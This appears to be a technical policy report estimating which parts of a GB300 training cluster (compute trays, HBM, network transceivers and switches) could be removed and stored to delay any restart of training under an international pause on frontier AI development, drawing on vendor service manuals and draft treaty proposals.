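# Which parts of an AI training cluster can be physically separated from its accelerators

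## What a training cluster is made of, and why its parts might be stored apart

An AI training cluster is a large group of specialised computers that work together to build one AI model. The biggest hold a hundred thousand chips or more and draw as much electricity as a city. *When the World's at Stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, calls such a cluster a "physical industrial installation". A cluster needs power, networking and cooling as well as chips.

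Several groups have drafted plans for states to halt the training of more powerful models, at least for some years. A state that joined such a halt could destroy the chips in its clusters or switch them off. It could also keep the chips but remove other parts, such as the optical modules, power equipment or cooling gear, and store them elsewhere. Nobody could then train a large model on that cluster until crews had brought the parts back and reinstalled them. The length of the delay would depend on which parts were removed, and therefore on how the cluster fits together.

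### From chip to building

An accelerator is the chip that does the calculating, such as an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU). The term covers the processor and everything else in its package, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and cannot be removed without it.

Engineers train a model by spreading the work over thousands of accelerators. Each group of accelerators processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, should change. The groups then exchange their proposed changes, and the cycle repeats. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that training Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, would require every group of 128 GPUs to send about 810 gigabytes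 and receive the same amount every 6.2 seconds. Accelerators alone therefore do not make a training cluster, which is why the other parts matter to a halt.

In NVIDIA's DGX GB200 rack system, the GPUs sit in compute trays, flat units that slide in and out of a cabinet. NVIDIA's *Hardware* page for the system lists four GPUs, two ordinary processors, some storage drives and four network adapters in each tray. The adapters are cards that link the tray to the rest of the cluster. Coolant flows through metal plates on the GPUs and processors, and fans cool everything else.

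An NVL72 rack, Nvidia's cabinet of 72 GPUs, consists mostly of 18 compute trays. Nine more trays hold NVLink switches, which pass data between the GPUs. Both kinds of tray plug into cable cartridges, blocks of copper cabling at the back of the rack. The switches and cartridges form the network inside the rack, called the scale-up network, which lets the 72 GPUs work as a unit.

The network between racks, or scale-out network, starts at the network adapters. A plug-in module called an optical transceiver turns the electrical signal into light. A fibre cable carries the light to a switch, where another transceiver turns it back into an electrical signal. The switches use either Ethernet or InfiniBand, a standard common in supercomputers.

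Power enters the rack as alternating current. Power shelves, each a drawer of power supplies, convert it to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it to the busbar, a metal conductor that runs down the back of the rack. A GB200 rack uses about 120 kilowatts, roughly the average demand of a hundred American homes, and nearly all of it becomes heat. Vertical pipes called manifolds carry coolant to and from the trays, and a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a pump and heat exchanger, transfers the heat to the building's water. The transformers, backup supplies, and chillers or cooling towers are part of the building, outside the racks.

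### The reference cluster

All the calculations below use one reference cluster of 1,400 GB300 NVL72 racks. The GB300 succeeds the GB200 and keeps the same tray arrangement.

| Part | Per rack | Reference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 100,800 |
| Compute trays | 18 | 25,200 |
| NVLink switch trays | 9 | 12,600 |
| Adapters for the network between racks | 72 | 100,800 |
| Power shelves | 8 | 11,200 |
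| Power supply units | 48 | 67,200 |

The counts of power shelves and supplies are based on NVIDIA's description of the GB200 layout. At the GB200's 120 kilowatts per rack, the reference cluster would draw 168 megawatts before cooling. The newer GPUs use more power, so the real figure would be higher.

A cluster of this size could exceed a proposed limit on AI training within hours. The best-developed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants states to prevent the creation of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs would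 need two years to do that much work. The reference cluster has 6,300 times as many GPUs, each considerably faster than an H100. Even at H100 speed, it would reach the limit in under three hours, and a run a hundred times larger would take about twelve days.

### Switching off, and what storage would add

The simplest way to halt a cluster is to turn its machines off, and the draft agreement relies on this. If inspectors cannot be sure that hardware is free of prohibited work, Article VII requires the operator to power it off, and inspectors or another approved method must keep confirming that it stays off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats a complete shutdown as the dependable last resort because an operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from a single point.

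Someone can also restore the power from that point. Not counting time for start-up checks, a government that expelled the inspectors from the reference cluster in the morning could exceed the treaty's limit that afternoon.

Arms controllers call a dash of this kind a breakout. Scher and colleagues define breakout time as the time from when a group starts trying to create a superintelligence until it succeeds. For a halt on training, it is more useful to measure the time from the decision to restart until the cluster has finished a prohibited run. If the power is merely off, nearly all of that time is training time, but if parts are stored apart, they must be reinstalled before training can start. This delay matters most for small violations. Two weeks of refitting would multiply the breakout time of a three-hour run by more than a hundred, but would only about double that of a twelve-day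 run.

Scher and colleagues considered lengthening breakout time by destroying existing chips, since a cheater would then have to build a chip industry first. They decided that the gain did not clearly justify losing the chips, given that inspectors can track them and check their use. Storing parts separately is harder to undo than a switch and, unlike destruction, lets the owner keep everything.

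Storing the parts apart would also make a restart easier to see, because lorries would have to leave a warehouse and crews would have to work in the halls for days. Inspectors already know how to watch a store of sealed objects. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. The draft agreement already requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and it lets inspectors observe the move. Negotiators could extend that rule to transceivers or busbars.

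Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for judging a step by the time it takes to undo. In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, a 1997 article in Scientific American, Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel argued that the United States and Russia should "de-alert" their missiles by keeping them but making them slower to launch. Both countries had large numbers of warheads ready to fly within minutes, on a warning that might be false. If a warhead is stored in a depot, a crew must fetch and mount it before launch, which gives leaders time to find out what is happening. The analogy is imperfect because a warhead is the scarce part of a nuclear missile, while the equipment stored under the scheme in question is more ordinary, and a determined government could buy some of it again. The state keeps its GPUs, which the LessWrong post *ai breakout time a mechanism for an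 enforceable ai pause* pairs with enriched uranium as the specific material that each technology needs.

Another long-standing objection to de-alerting was that in a crisis, two states might race to put their weapons back together. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to show how the same problem arises with AI. It considers a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme catches up faster the longer the pause has lasted. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 after two years. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs once catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9.

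Gan does not model stored parts, and the numbers are illustrative, but they allow a rough estimate. Around month 19, the catch-up time shrinks by a little over a fifth of a month each month, so if storage delayed the cheat by one month, the agreement might last about four months longer. That holds only if the other side can respond at once. In the model, a country responds to cheating by restarting its own development, and Gan subtracts any delay in restarting from the time available. If both countries had stored their parts, both would need the month, and the gain would cancel out. They would still get an earlier warning, because the time available would start when the lorries moved. Clusters that either country builds during the pause would also have to enter the regime with their parts already missing, or the stored parts of the old clusters would matter less every year.

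### What the existing proposals contain

None of the leading proposals appears to use stored parts in this way. Scher and colleagues come close in their definition of "AI hardware", which includes networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment as well as chips. But their consolidation rules focus on chips. States must gather every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days and register the chips and the connections between them. The power-off rule in Article VII applies to AI hardware in the broad sense, but it only requires switching the equipment off and letting inspectors check it, not removing any parts.

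Scher and Thiergart, also writing for MIRI, come closer to the idea of storing parts separately. They list unplugging a whole data centre, or single servers, among the measures that states could adopt within a year. They add that AI chips need racks, cooling and networking to run, so an owner could show in many ways that they are idle, for example by having them "stacked on a table instead of in server racks". They do not estimate how long it would take to put the chips back. Elsewhere they discuss limits on the bandwidth between groups of chips, the subject of MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, and note that inspectors could enforce these by plugging and unplugging cables. They point out that a state can easily reverse such limits, which is an advantage if large training becomes safe but a drawback if a new government abandons the treaty. They conclude that measures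 meant to last for decades would have to be more permanent than a change of networking equipment.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, also want a halt that governments can reverse once they are sure of safety. For data centres, they propose kill-switches, bandwidth limits and outside measurements of what the chips are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, instead proposes that states install special verification hardware in data centres and check computations in a facility that both sides trust, so that the machines can keep running.

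Koopmanschap and Barten made the widest check, sorting the measures in eight proposals, including the Oxford report and both the draft agreement and the 2024 report from MIRI. Five of the eight include limits on bandwidth or latency, four include kill-switches and one includes moving chips into monitored facilities. They have no category for removing components and storing them. Because they group similar policies together, they could have missed a passing remark in one of the eight, but they are unlikely to have missed a worked-out scheme. One likely reason for the gap is that most of these authors want permitted AI services to continue, and a state that keeps using its chips under supervision has a reason to stay in the treaty. Taking a cluster apart would end some or all of that use, depending on which part is removed.

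### Three tests for each part

A part is worth storing separately only if both it and the connectors it leaves behind can survive removal, months or years apart, and refitting. Otherwise, a state that agrees to store the part has in effect agreed to destroy its equipment, and states would be much harder to persuade to do that.

Removing the part must also stop large training, rather than slow it a little or stop it only until the owner borrows a substitute from another building. Whether it does can depend on the size of the run, because a single rack of 72 GPUs remains a powerful computer without any network to its neighbours. Under the draft agreement, even one such rack is big enough to need monitoring.

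Finally, the part must take a long time to put back. Unit time is the number of crew-hours needed to refit one item, excluding tests of the whole cluster. Reinstallation time runs from the order to put the parts back until the cluster can run a large training job, so it includes transport, refitting and those final tests. It depends on both unit time and the number of crews. Suppose one crew can refit a part in six minutes and the reference cluster has 100,800 of them, for a total of 10,080 crew-hours. Fifty crews working around the clock would finish in a little over eight days, but five hundred would finish in less than one. A government that trained enough crews beforehand could therefore remove most of the delay, unless something other than labour limits the speed.

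## Why the accelerator and its memory come out only as one piece

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be the best part of the reference cluster to lock away if a crew could remove it. A GPU holds the model it is working on in HBM and reads from it constantly, so without HBM the processor has almost no data to work on. Ordinary memory is too slow for a cheat to use instead. Each GPU in a GB300 rack exchanges data with its HBM at 8 terabytes a second, according to Lenovo, which sells the racks. The ordinary memory on the same board runs at 384 gigabytes a second, and two GPUs would have to share it.

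The trouble is that the memory would not survive removal and refitting in usable form, because of the way the factory attaches it.

### How the factory attaches the memory

An HBM stack is a pile of memory chips, or dies, on top of a base die that controls them. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* analyzes a stack that Micron made for the B300, the GPU in a GB300 rack. The stack has twelve memory dies and holds 36 gigabytes. Tiny dots of solder (microbumps) join each die to the next, and metal-filled holes carry signals and power up through the stack. An and Zhao (2026), in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, write that manufacturers thin these dies to about one twenty-fifth of the usual thickness, which makes them far more likely to warp.

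The memory stacks sit beside the processor on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports more than a thousand wires between one stack and the processor. Neither a circuit board nor the substrate, the small board at the bottom of the package, can hold wires that close together. The stack also has to sit right against the processor's edge, since longer wires would add delay and use more energy. That leaves no room for a socket like the one that holds a memory module in a desktop computer.

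TechInsights (2025) found eight memory stacks beside the two large processor dies in the B200, the B300's predecessor. The B300 also has eight, so the reference cluster contains 806,400 memory stacks.

To remove a memory stack, workers would have to take off the cooling plate and heat the package until the microbumps under that stack melted, without disturbing the other seven stacks or the processor. They would also have to break the underfill, a hard resin that fills the gap beneath the chips, and then lift off the stack, which is less than a millimetre thick. Refitting it would be harder still, because they would have to clean the old solder and resin from the interposer, line up the contacts, bond them, add fresh resin and test the result. Patel and colleagues put the spacing of the connections inside a stack at around 40 thousandths of a millimetre, and the machines that bond the dies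 must place each die to within a few thousandths or better.

Such machines stand in clean rooms at chip-packaging plants, and even the plants' owners need the toolmakers' help to keep them running. In April 2025 the toolmaker Hanmi pulled its service engineers out of the factories of SK Hynix, a leading HBM manufacturer, in a dispute over orders. Patel and colleagues estimated that without them SK Hynix would have to stop shipping its main products within months, perhaps weeks. A data-centre crew with screwdrivers and a lift has nothing close to this equipment or expertise.

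Small failure rates would also add up. To show why tall stacks are hard to make, Patel and colleagues assume that each layer bonds correctly 99% of the time, which leaves about 87% of twelve-layer stacks usable. If refitting a complete stack also worked 99% of the time, which is a generous guess, about 8% of GPUs would have at least one bad stack afterward, since each GPU has eight. In the reference cluster, that is some 7,800 GPUs.

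Owners have a strong reason to want replaceable stacks, because HBM faults are the most common cause of GPU failure in the data that Patel and colleagues cite from large cloud companies. Those companies would save many expensive processors if technicians could swap a faulty stack, but Lenovo's repair instructions describe replacing the whole GPU, not individual stacks.

A laboratory can remove a memory stack from an accelerator. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, extracted the Micron stack from a B300, then cut through it, X-rayed it and stripped it layer by layer. The firm was studying how Micron had built the stack, so it did not need the stack to work afterwards.

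### The memory that Chinese firms recovered

One article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), does describe people recovering HBM for reuse. According to the article, Chinese companies could obtain export-controlled memory by desoldering it.

The trade depended on a gap in the export rules, which banned shipments of bare HBM stacks to China but allowed chips that contained HBM, as long as the chips were not too powerful. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung's distributor CoAsia Electronics shipped HBM2E, an older generation, to the chip-design company Faraday. Faraday had the packaging company SPIL mount the memory beside a cheap logic chip, then sent the combined package to China, where buyers could melt the memory off.

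The original report put "package" in quotation marks because its authors suspected that the product was made only to be taken apart. They thought that the packagers used very weak solder with a low melting point, but said this was a guess. Their evidence for the wider story included CoAsia's soaring revenue. When SemiAnalysis repeated the report in August 2025, it dropped the remark about solder and referred to memory reclaimed "from GPU packages". A reader who saw only the later version could easily conclude that the firms were stripping ordinary working GPUs.

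Even if the guess about solder is wrong and SPIL used its normal process, the case would offer little to a state that wants to use its GPUs again. The buyers wanted only the memory and could throw the logic chip away, whereas a state that stores HBM as a reversible halt needs the processor, the interposer and all eight stacks to survive. The buyers also never had to reattach the memory in the field, because using it meant bonding it into a new accelerator at a packaging plant. The report is still serious for export control, since it suggests that a determined buyer can harvest memory from a finished product.

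### The smallest piece a crew can pull out

Soldered parts are easier to move when they sit outside the package. Khan's *A Huge Inventory of GeForce RTX 5090* describes a Chinese company that takes the GPU chip and memory off Nvidia's gaming cards and mounts them on a custom circuit board for AI systems. On those cards, the memory chips sit separately on the board around the GPU, connected by wiring that a board can carry. A similar workshop might lift a data-centre GPU off its board with the HBM still attached, but it would have to do this for 100,800 GPUs and then solder each one back.

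Some data-centre GPUs can be removed without soldering. Nvidia also supplies the B300 as a plug-in module for servers that hold eight GPUs. In Lenovo's *Remove a GPU and heat sink module*, two people with a lifting device pull out the server's inner chassis, remove a fan assembly and the drawer that holds the GPUs, and fit a guide over the module. They then undo four screws and lift the module out by hand. The heat sink stays attached because Lenovo treats it and the GPU as one part.

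Refitting a module takes more care. Lenovo's *Install a GPU and heat sink module* calls for two people to tighten diagonally opposite screws at the same time, in three stages of increasing torque. They must first inspect the connectors and replace the module or the baseboard beneath it if they find damage or debris. They may also need to update the firmware. Crews could instead try to store the baseboard with all eight GPUs attached, but Lenovo's *Remove the GPU baseboard* instructs them to take off every module before undoing the board's seventeen screws. On one Dell server, the whole GPU tray slides out once a technician has removed the fans and ten screws, and two people can carry it.

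A cluster of 100,800 GPUs in this form would fill 12,600 servers, and removing all the modules would mean undoing 403,200 screws. The work is slow, but an ordinary trained technician can do it and reverse it, and the HBM stays safely inside the module throughout.

The reference cluster offers no such option. According to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's Christmas Present*, the GB200 generation puts the GPUs, the CPU, its memory and the power circuitry on one circuit board, known as Bianca. Nvidia planned to put each GPU on a plug-in module in the GB300. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA suppliers solve AI rack issues*, it returned to Bianca to ship sooner and kept the new layout, called Cordelia, for later products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, citing Financial Times reporting, attributes the return to installation problems at two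 suppliers and adds that owners cannot replace individual GPUs on the older board.

Lenovo's parts list for the GB300 fits that account. Each compute tray has two boards, each with one ordinary processor and two GPUs, and the list has no separate entry for a GPU. Lenovo also labels the GPUs "SXM7", which is confusing because SXM is Nvidia's name for its plug-in format. The parts list is better evidence than the label, and Lenovo says that replacing the soldered processor requires replacing the whole module.

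Technicians could take the two boards out of a tray at a repair bench, but they would have to open the cooling loop and disconnect dozens of cables, and the rest of the tray would be useless without the boards. The tray is therefore the practical unit to remove. It weighs 29 kilograms and slides out of the front of the rack.

Owners do not normally do even this on their own authority. Nvidia's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* lists power supplies, the power management module and cache drives as the parts customers can obtain and replace in their own data centre. It directs them to Nvidia's support staff for other parts and for help with moving the system. Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines* reserve service work for Lenovo-certified technicians, although others may do it if they have the technical information and accept responsibility. A government would therefore want the manufacturers' help, or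 practised crews, both to take a cluster apart and to put it back together.

### Taking out a compute tray

Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* covers every step from a powered-off tray to a strapped pallet. Lenovo wrote it for returning faulty trays, but a crew could follow the same steps to remove all the trays from a data hall.

The technician shuts the tray down, disconnects the cables at the front, and releases the tray with two handles. The tray slides forward until it stops, and a latch on each rail then frees it so that it can go onto a lift. Nobody has to reach behind the rack, because the rear cables and liquid cooling are "blind mate", meaning that they connect and disconnect by themselves as the tray moves (NVIDIA, 2025). Lenovo warns that the rack could tip if several trays are left open at once, so a crew empties each rack one tray at a time.

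With the tray on the lift, the technician covers the four NVLink connectors at the back, caps the two coolant connectors and then removes the rails. Draining the coolant left in the metal plates and tubes takes the most equipment. The technician uncaps the coolant connectors, attaches a drain hose to the left one and releases the pressure into a container. An air compressor attached to the right one then blows out the remaining liquid for about five minutes at 25 pounds per square inch (psi), somewhat less than the pressure in a car tyre.

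The technician must immediately flush the tray with nitrogen for at least five seconds, then close the outlet and fill the loop to 25 psi. The dry nitrogen keeps air and moisture away from the metal, and the pressure lets the next crew detect leaks. A tag records the date and time, the technician's name, the pressure and the coolant type. The caps go back on, and the tray goes into a plastic bag with a tamper label, then into a cushioned carton. A pallet holds at most four cartons.

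The reference cluster's 25,200 trays would fill 6,300 pallets, and the trays alone would weigh about 730 tonnes. At 26 pallets per lorry, the move would take about 240 loads. Unstacked, the pallets would cover slightly more than a football pitch, so a modest depot could hold them.

Lenovo designed the packing for shipping, however, and a halt could last for years. Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack* warns that the nitrogen pressure falls over time and advises technicians to log it to learn the normal rate. Staff at a depot would occasionally need to open cartons, read the gauges and top up the gas. Inspectors would have to attend and reseal the cartons, which is inconvenient but would also give them a regular count.

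To refit a tray, the crew releases the nitrogen and pumps in coolant until no more bubbles appear. They open and close a valve several times to drive out trapped air, then move the rails from the rack to the tray and tighten them. Next they take the dust covers off the tray's connectors and the rack's cable cartridges and inspect both. Lenovo forbids using a tray with a damaged, missing or dirty connector. The crew then slides the tray in, locks it with the handles and reconnects the front cables. Lenovo marks the leak check as optional, but the crew cannot skip filling the tray with coolant.

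Lenovo gives no total time. Judging by the steps, a practised crew of two would probably need about half an hour per tray, or nine hours per rack and 12,600 crew-hours for the cluster. Much of the filling could be done at benches away from the racks, so several trays could be in progress at once.

### What Nvidia's speed figures measure

Most of the far shorter times reported in the press are for a different job, building a tray from its components in a factory. In Fast Company's *Where Nvidia is going, it doesn't need cables*, Andrew Bell, a senior vice president at Nvidia, says that a GB200 or GB300 tray takes two to three hours to assemble, and a tray for Vera Rubin, the next generation, takes five minutes. The older tray has 50 or 60 internal cables, and when production began workers had about a 20% chance of assembling a tray correctly the first time. The Vera Rubin tray has two cables,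 and Bell puts the chance at 95%.

A crew doesn't remove any of those cables when it slides a finished tray out of a rack. Refitting a GB300 tray therefore takes far less than Bell's two to three hours. His five minutes for a Vera Rubin tray don't include the draining, filling, carrying and reconnecting it would still need after storage.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the other well-known comparison. In NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of his GTC keynote, he presents the Vera Rubin system and says that installation, which used to take two days, now takes two hours. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* wrongly applies this to the installation of "AI data centers". Huang was showing a single system, and he went on to speak of shorter manufacturing time.

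By Bell's figures, a rack's 18 compute trays take 36 to 54 hours to build at two to three hours each, or about two days, and an hour and a half at five minutes each. Huang may have meant some other operation, but these totals match his closely enough to treat his figure as the time to assemble a rack's worth of equipment. It is not a suitable basis for estimating how fast a state could refill empty racks.

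Only one of the published times starts when the rack reaches the data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* reports Nvidia's statement that staff switch on a Vera Rubin rack 47 minutes after the lorry arrives. The rack presumably arrives with its trays already in place, and switching it on is a long way from running a training job across 1,400 racks. Still, the figure is a reason against storing complete racks, because a state that stored its racks intact might reinstall them much faster than one that had removed the trays and packed them separately.

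Vera Rubin also shrinks the smallest removable unit from a tray to a board. Nvidia showed the same visitors a retention arm that lets each of the tray's two main boards slide in or out within seconds. Each board carries two GPUs, with their HBM still bonded inside the packages. With this generation, crews could store boards instead of trays, but a thief would also have less to carry.

### Storing the trays instead of everything else

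Removing the trays is the reverse of the scheme usually discussed, because the accelerators go to the depot while the racks, switches, power equipment and cooling stay in place.

Removing whole GB300 trays has the advantage that an empty rack cannot train anything, and its owner cannot fill it with improvised parts. Nobody can quietly buy 25,200 of these trays, so they are the part of the cluster most like the warheads in a de-alerting plan. The MIRI draft's notice rule for moving AI chips, as written, would also cover moving them.

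The drawback of removing the trays is that the state's most valuable and sensitive equipment becomes portable. One pallet holds 16 GPUs, each much faster than an H100, so a single missing pallet would exceed the draft agreement's registration threshold. A diverted tray would also work in any other GB300 rack with a free slot. A missing lorry would matter less if inspectors left the accelerators in the hall and took away heavy equipment that is less valuable and sensitive. Removing the trays also ends every permitted use of the cluster and the income from it.

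Whether the trade is worthwhile depends mostly on who controls the depot. If the state guards its own trays a few kilometres from the empty racks, it can break the seals and start refitting the same day. A depot in another country, or one that opens only with a second government's key, would make the trays much harder to seize, though few states would agree to send their best chips abroad.

Inspectors would also have to ask for the spare trays, because a count of occupied slots in the hall would miss all of them. Lenovo recommends that customers keep at least 2% extra trays on site. For the reference cluster, that means at least 504 trays with 2,016 GPUs, enough to fill 28 racks.

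## Removing the network between racks: transceivers, fibre and switches

A state can leave its GPUs in the hall if it removes the network between racks instead of the compute trays. Most of the network's parts are small, and technicians already pull them out by hand for repairs. The drawback is the number of parts, since a full network for the reference cluster contains about 600,000 transceivers, 600,000 fibre cables and 10,000 switches.

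### The path from one rack to another

A link between racks starts at a GPU's network adapter. NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, part of its reference design for GB300 clusters, lists four ConnectX-8 adapters in each tray, mounted in pairs on two small boards and each carrying 800 gigabits a second. A transceiver slightly longer than a finger, with two sockets for fibre, plugs into each adapter's port at the front of the rack.

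Two fibre cables run from those sockets to two leaf switches, the first switches on the path. The cables go to different switches because NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* divides the network into two identical halves, called planes, and gives each GPU a 400-gigabit link to both. If one plane has a fault, the other keeps working. Within a plane, each leaf switch serves one GPU position, so one switch connects to the first GPU in every tray of two racks, another to the second, and so on. A cable plugged into the wrong leaf switch therefore breaks this pattern, even if the link works.

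The leaf switch reads the data's destination. If the destination GPU is on the same switch, the data goes straight back down. Data for a more distant rack goes up to a spine switch, which connects many leaf switches, then down to the destination's leaf switch and on to its tray. The route through the spine uses four cables and eight transceivers, since every cable has a transceiver at each end.

### Counting the parts

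For each rack, NVIDIA lists 72 transceivers in the compute trays, 72 in the leaf switches they connect to, and 144 fibre cables between them. The number of transceivers and cables between switches depends on the size of the cluster. The largest example, with eight racks, has another 144 of each per rack.

Eight racks need only leaf and spine switches, but the reference cluster needs a third layer because its switches don't have enough ports. Each switch in these designs has 128 ports at 400 gigabits. To give every GPU its full network speed, a leaf switch can use at most half of its ports for trays, because it needs as many for spine switches. A spine switch can connect to 128 leaf switches, so one plane with two layers can serve at most 128 × 64 = 8,192 GPUs. Cisco's own network design for GB300 racks (Cisco, 2026) stops at 4,608. The reason seems to be that NVIDIA's software is designed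 for leaf switches that each serve only two racks. That uses 36 of the 64 ports, and 128 × 36 = 4,608.

The reference cluster has about 22 times as many GPUs as the two-layer limit, so it also needs super-spine switches, which connect groups of spine switches to each other. Cisco's counts for a three-layer network go up to 1,024 racks, or 73,728 GPUs, which need 7,552 switches, 442,368 transceivers and 442,368 cables. The figures below for 1,400 racks use the same ratios. Three layers can serve almost 295,000 GPUs even when the leaf switches are partly empty, so the reference cluster would not need a fourth.

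| Part | Per rack, 8-rack cluster | Per rack, reference cluster | Reference cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transceivers in compute trays | 72 | 72 | 100,800 |
| Transceivers in leaf switches, facing trays | 72 | 72 | 100,800 |
| Transceivers between switches | 144 | 288 | 403,200 |
| Cables from trays to leaf switches | 144 | 144 | 201,600 |
| Cables between switches | 144 | 288 | 403,200 |
| Leaf switches | 4 | 4 | 5,600 |
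| Spine switches | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3,150 |
| Super-spine switches | none | 1.125 | 1,575 |

The choice between Ethernet and InfiniBand hardly changes the number of switches. NVIDIA (2025) lists 512 leaf, 384 spine and 144 core switches for an InfiniBand network that joins 9,216 GPUs in the older GB200 racks ("core" is the InfiniBand name for the top layer). Cisco lists the same numbers for an Ethernet network of that size.

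*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Microsoft use fewer transceivers and switches in the networks that train their biggest models. They split each adapter's 800 gigabits per second into four or eight slower links, each on its own plane. With eight links, a switch has 512 slow ports instead of 64 fast ones, and two layers of switches can serve 512 × 256 = 131,072 GPUs. Such a network needs two-thirds as many transceivers and three-fifths as many switches as a three-layer one. For the reference cluster, that would mean about 403,000 transceivers and, if every port were used, about 4,700 switches. The three-layer totals are therefore the high end of the range. Both designs have 100,800 transceivers in the compute trays.

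Each tray also connects to a second network, which an agreement could easily leave out. This network carries stored data, management traffic and users' requests. The tray reaches it through a separate adapter with two 400-gigabit ports, which give it a quarter of the combined speed of the tray's four main adapters. Cisco's larger designs reduce the capacity higher up in this network to about 22 gigabits a second per GPU, compared with 800 on the main network. That is slow for training but still substantial. Removing the tray-side transceivers from this network would mean removing another 50,400 modules, and would cut the trays off from the storage and users that permitted work depends on.

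### Taking out the transceivers

The smallest useful job is to remove the 100,800 transceivers in the compute trays. This disconnects every GPU from the main network at the GPU end, so it works with any switch design.

The crew first makes sure the cables are labelled, because someone will have to put each one back where it came from. NVIDIA's cable guidelines advise operators to label every cable at both ends and along its length, and to use coloured ties to show where it goes. If the operator followed that advice, the crew only has to check the labels and photograph each tray. If not, the crew has to write 201,600 labels, each giving a rack, tray, adapter and socket. The transceivers don't need labels, because modules of the same type are interchangeable.

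A technician then unplugs the two fibre connectors and caps them, pulls the module out by its tab, caps its sockets and puts a blank plug in the empty port. Cables are sometimes so dense that technicians find it easier to pull on the cable than to get a finger to the module, according to Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*. The team, which builds repair robots for data centres at Microsoft, designed its robot's gripper to put no pressure on the fibre. A tray has four of these modules along its front and a switch can have 64, so crews will probably damage fewer fibres at the tray than at the switch.

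A transceiver module weighs roughly 120 grams. All the tray-side modules would weigh about 12 tonnes and fit in one lorry, while the trays would need about 240 lorry loads. Removing every transceiver in the network would mean taking out 604,800 modules, weighing about 73 tonnes.

Transceivers are simpler to store than the trays, which need nitrogen and pressure checks. Static electricity can kill a transceiver's laser or its electronics, so crews wear grounded wrist straps and pack the modules in antistatic trays. The electrical contacts are gold, but Hong and colleagues point out that even gold contacts can oxidise and corrode. A sealed bag with a drying agent is an inexpensive precaution for storage over several years, and the caps stay on throughout.

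Unplugging a connector once does it almost no harm. *The Apache Point Observatory Galactic Evolution Experiment (APOGEE) Spectrographs* (2019) describes a telescope instrument whose staff repeatedly plugged and unplugged a fibre link with MTP connectors, a brand of the multi-fibre type that AI clusters use. When a part broke, the connectors had gone through about 10,000 cycles, ten times their design life. Removing and refitting a connector would use one of the roughly 1,000 cycles it is designed for.

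Transceivers are much easier to replace with substitutes. Modules dock, latch and make electrical contact according to a common standard, so one from another supplier or data centre will usually fit. This protects operators from shortages, but it would also help a government that wanted to cheat, and 12 tonnes of modules are easy to hide. Inspectors would have to monitor transceiver sales as well as the depot.

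For links of a few metres, operators often use copper cables with the plugs already attached, which need no separate transceiver. A crew could therefore also use copper to join neighbouring racks through a nearby switch, but not to wire the whole cluster. *Physical Deployability Matters*, by Google's Mogul and Wilkes (2023), cites Amazon's experience with 2.5-metre copper cables, which grew from 6.7 to 11 millimetres thick as speeds rose from 100 to 400 gigabits per second. Amazon needed 256 of them in a rack and gave up on plain copper because the thicker cables were too stiff and bulky.

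### Cleaning and refitting

Dirt is the main hazard when the modules go back in. Light travels through each fibre's core, and a speck of dust on the end can block or scatter it. NVIDIA's small clusters use multimode fibre, with a core 50 thousandths of a millimetre wide, for links of up to 50 metres. Single-mode fibre has a core about nine thousandths of a millimetre wide, so a smaller speck can ruin the link. Cisco specifies single-mode fibre for its compute network, and a hall of 1,400 racks would need it for the longer runs.

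The usual standard for connector cleanliness is IEC 61300-3-35, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It divides the end of a fibre into zones and limits the scratches and dirt in each, most strictly over the core. A technician inspects the connector under a microscope and, if it fails, cleans it and inspects it again before plugging it in. Each cable in this network uses eight fibres, four in each direction, and every one has to pass. The tray-side job alone involves 1.6 million fibre ends, not counting the matching faces inside the transceivers.

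*Maintaining Fiber Performance in Robotic Systems*, from the trade magazine Cabling Installation & Maintenance, lists lint-free wipes, cleaning sticks and optical-grade fluids as the normal tools for cleaning fibre connectors. It also names handling and repeated disconnection as sources of contamination, so a crew that unplugs connectors for storage introduces some of the dirt that the next crew must clean off. Dust caps help, but they can carry dust too, so a careful crew would inspect even connectors that had stayed capped.

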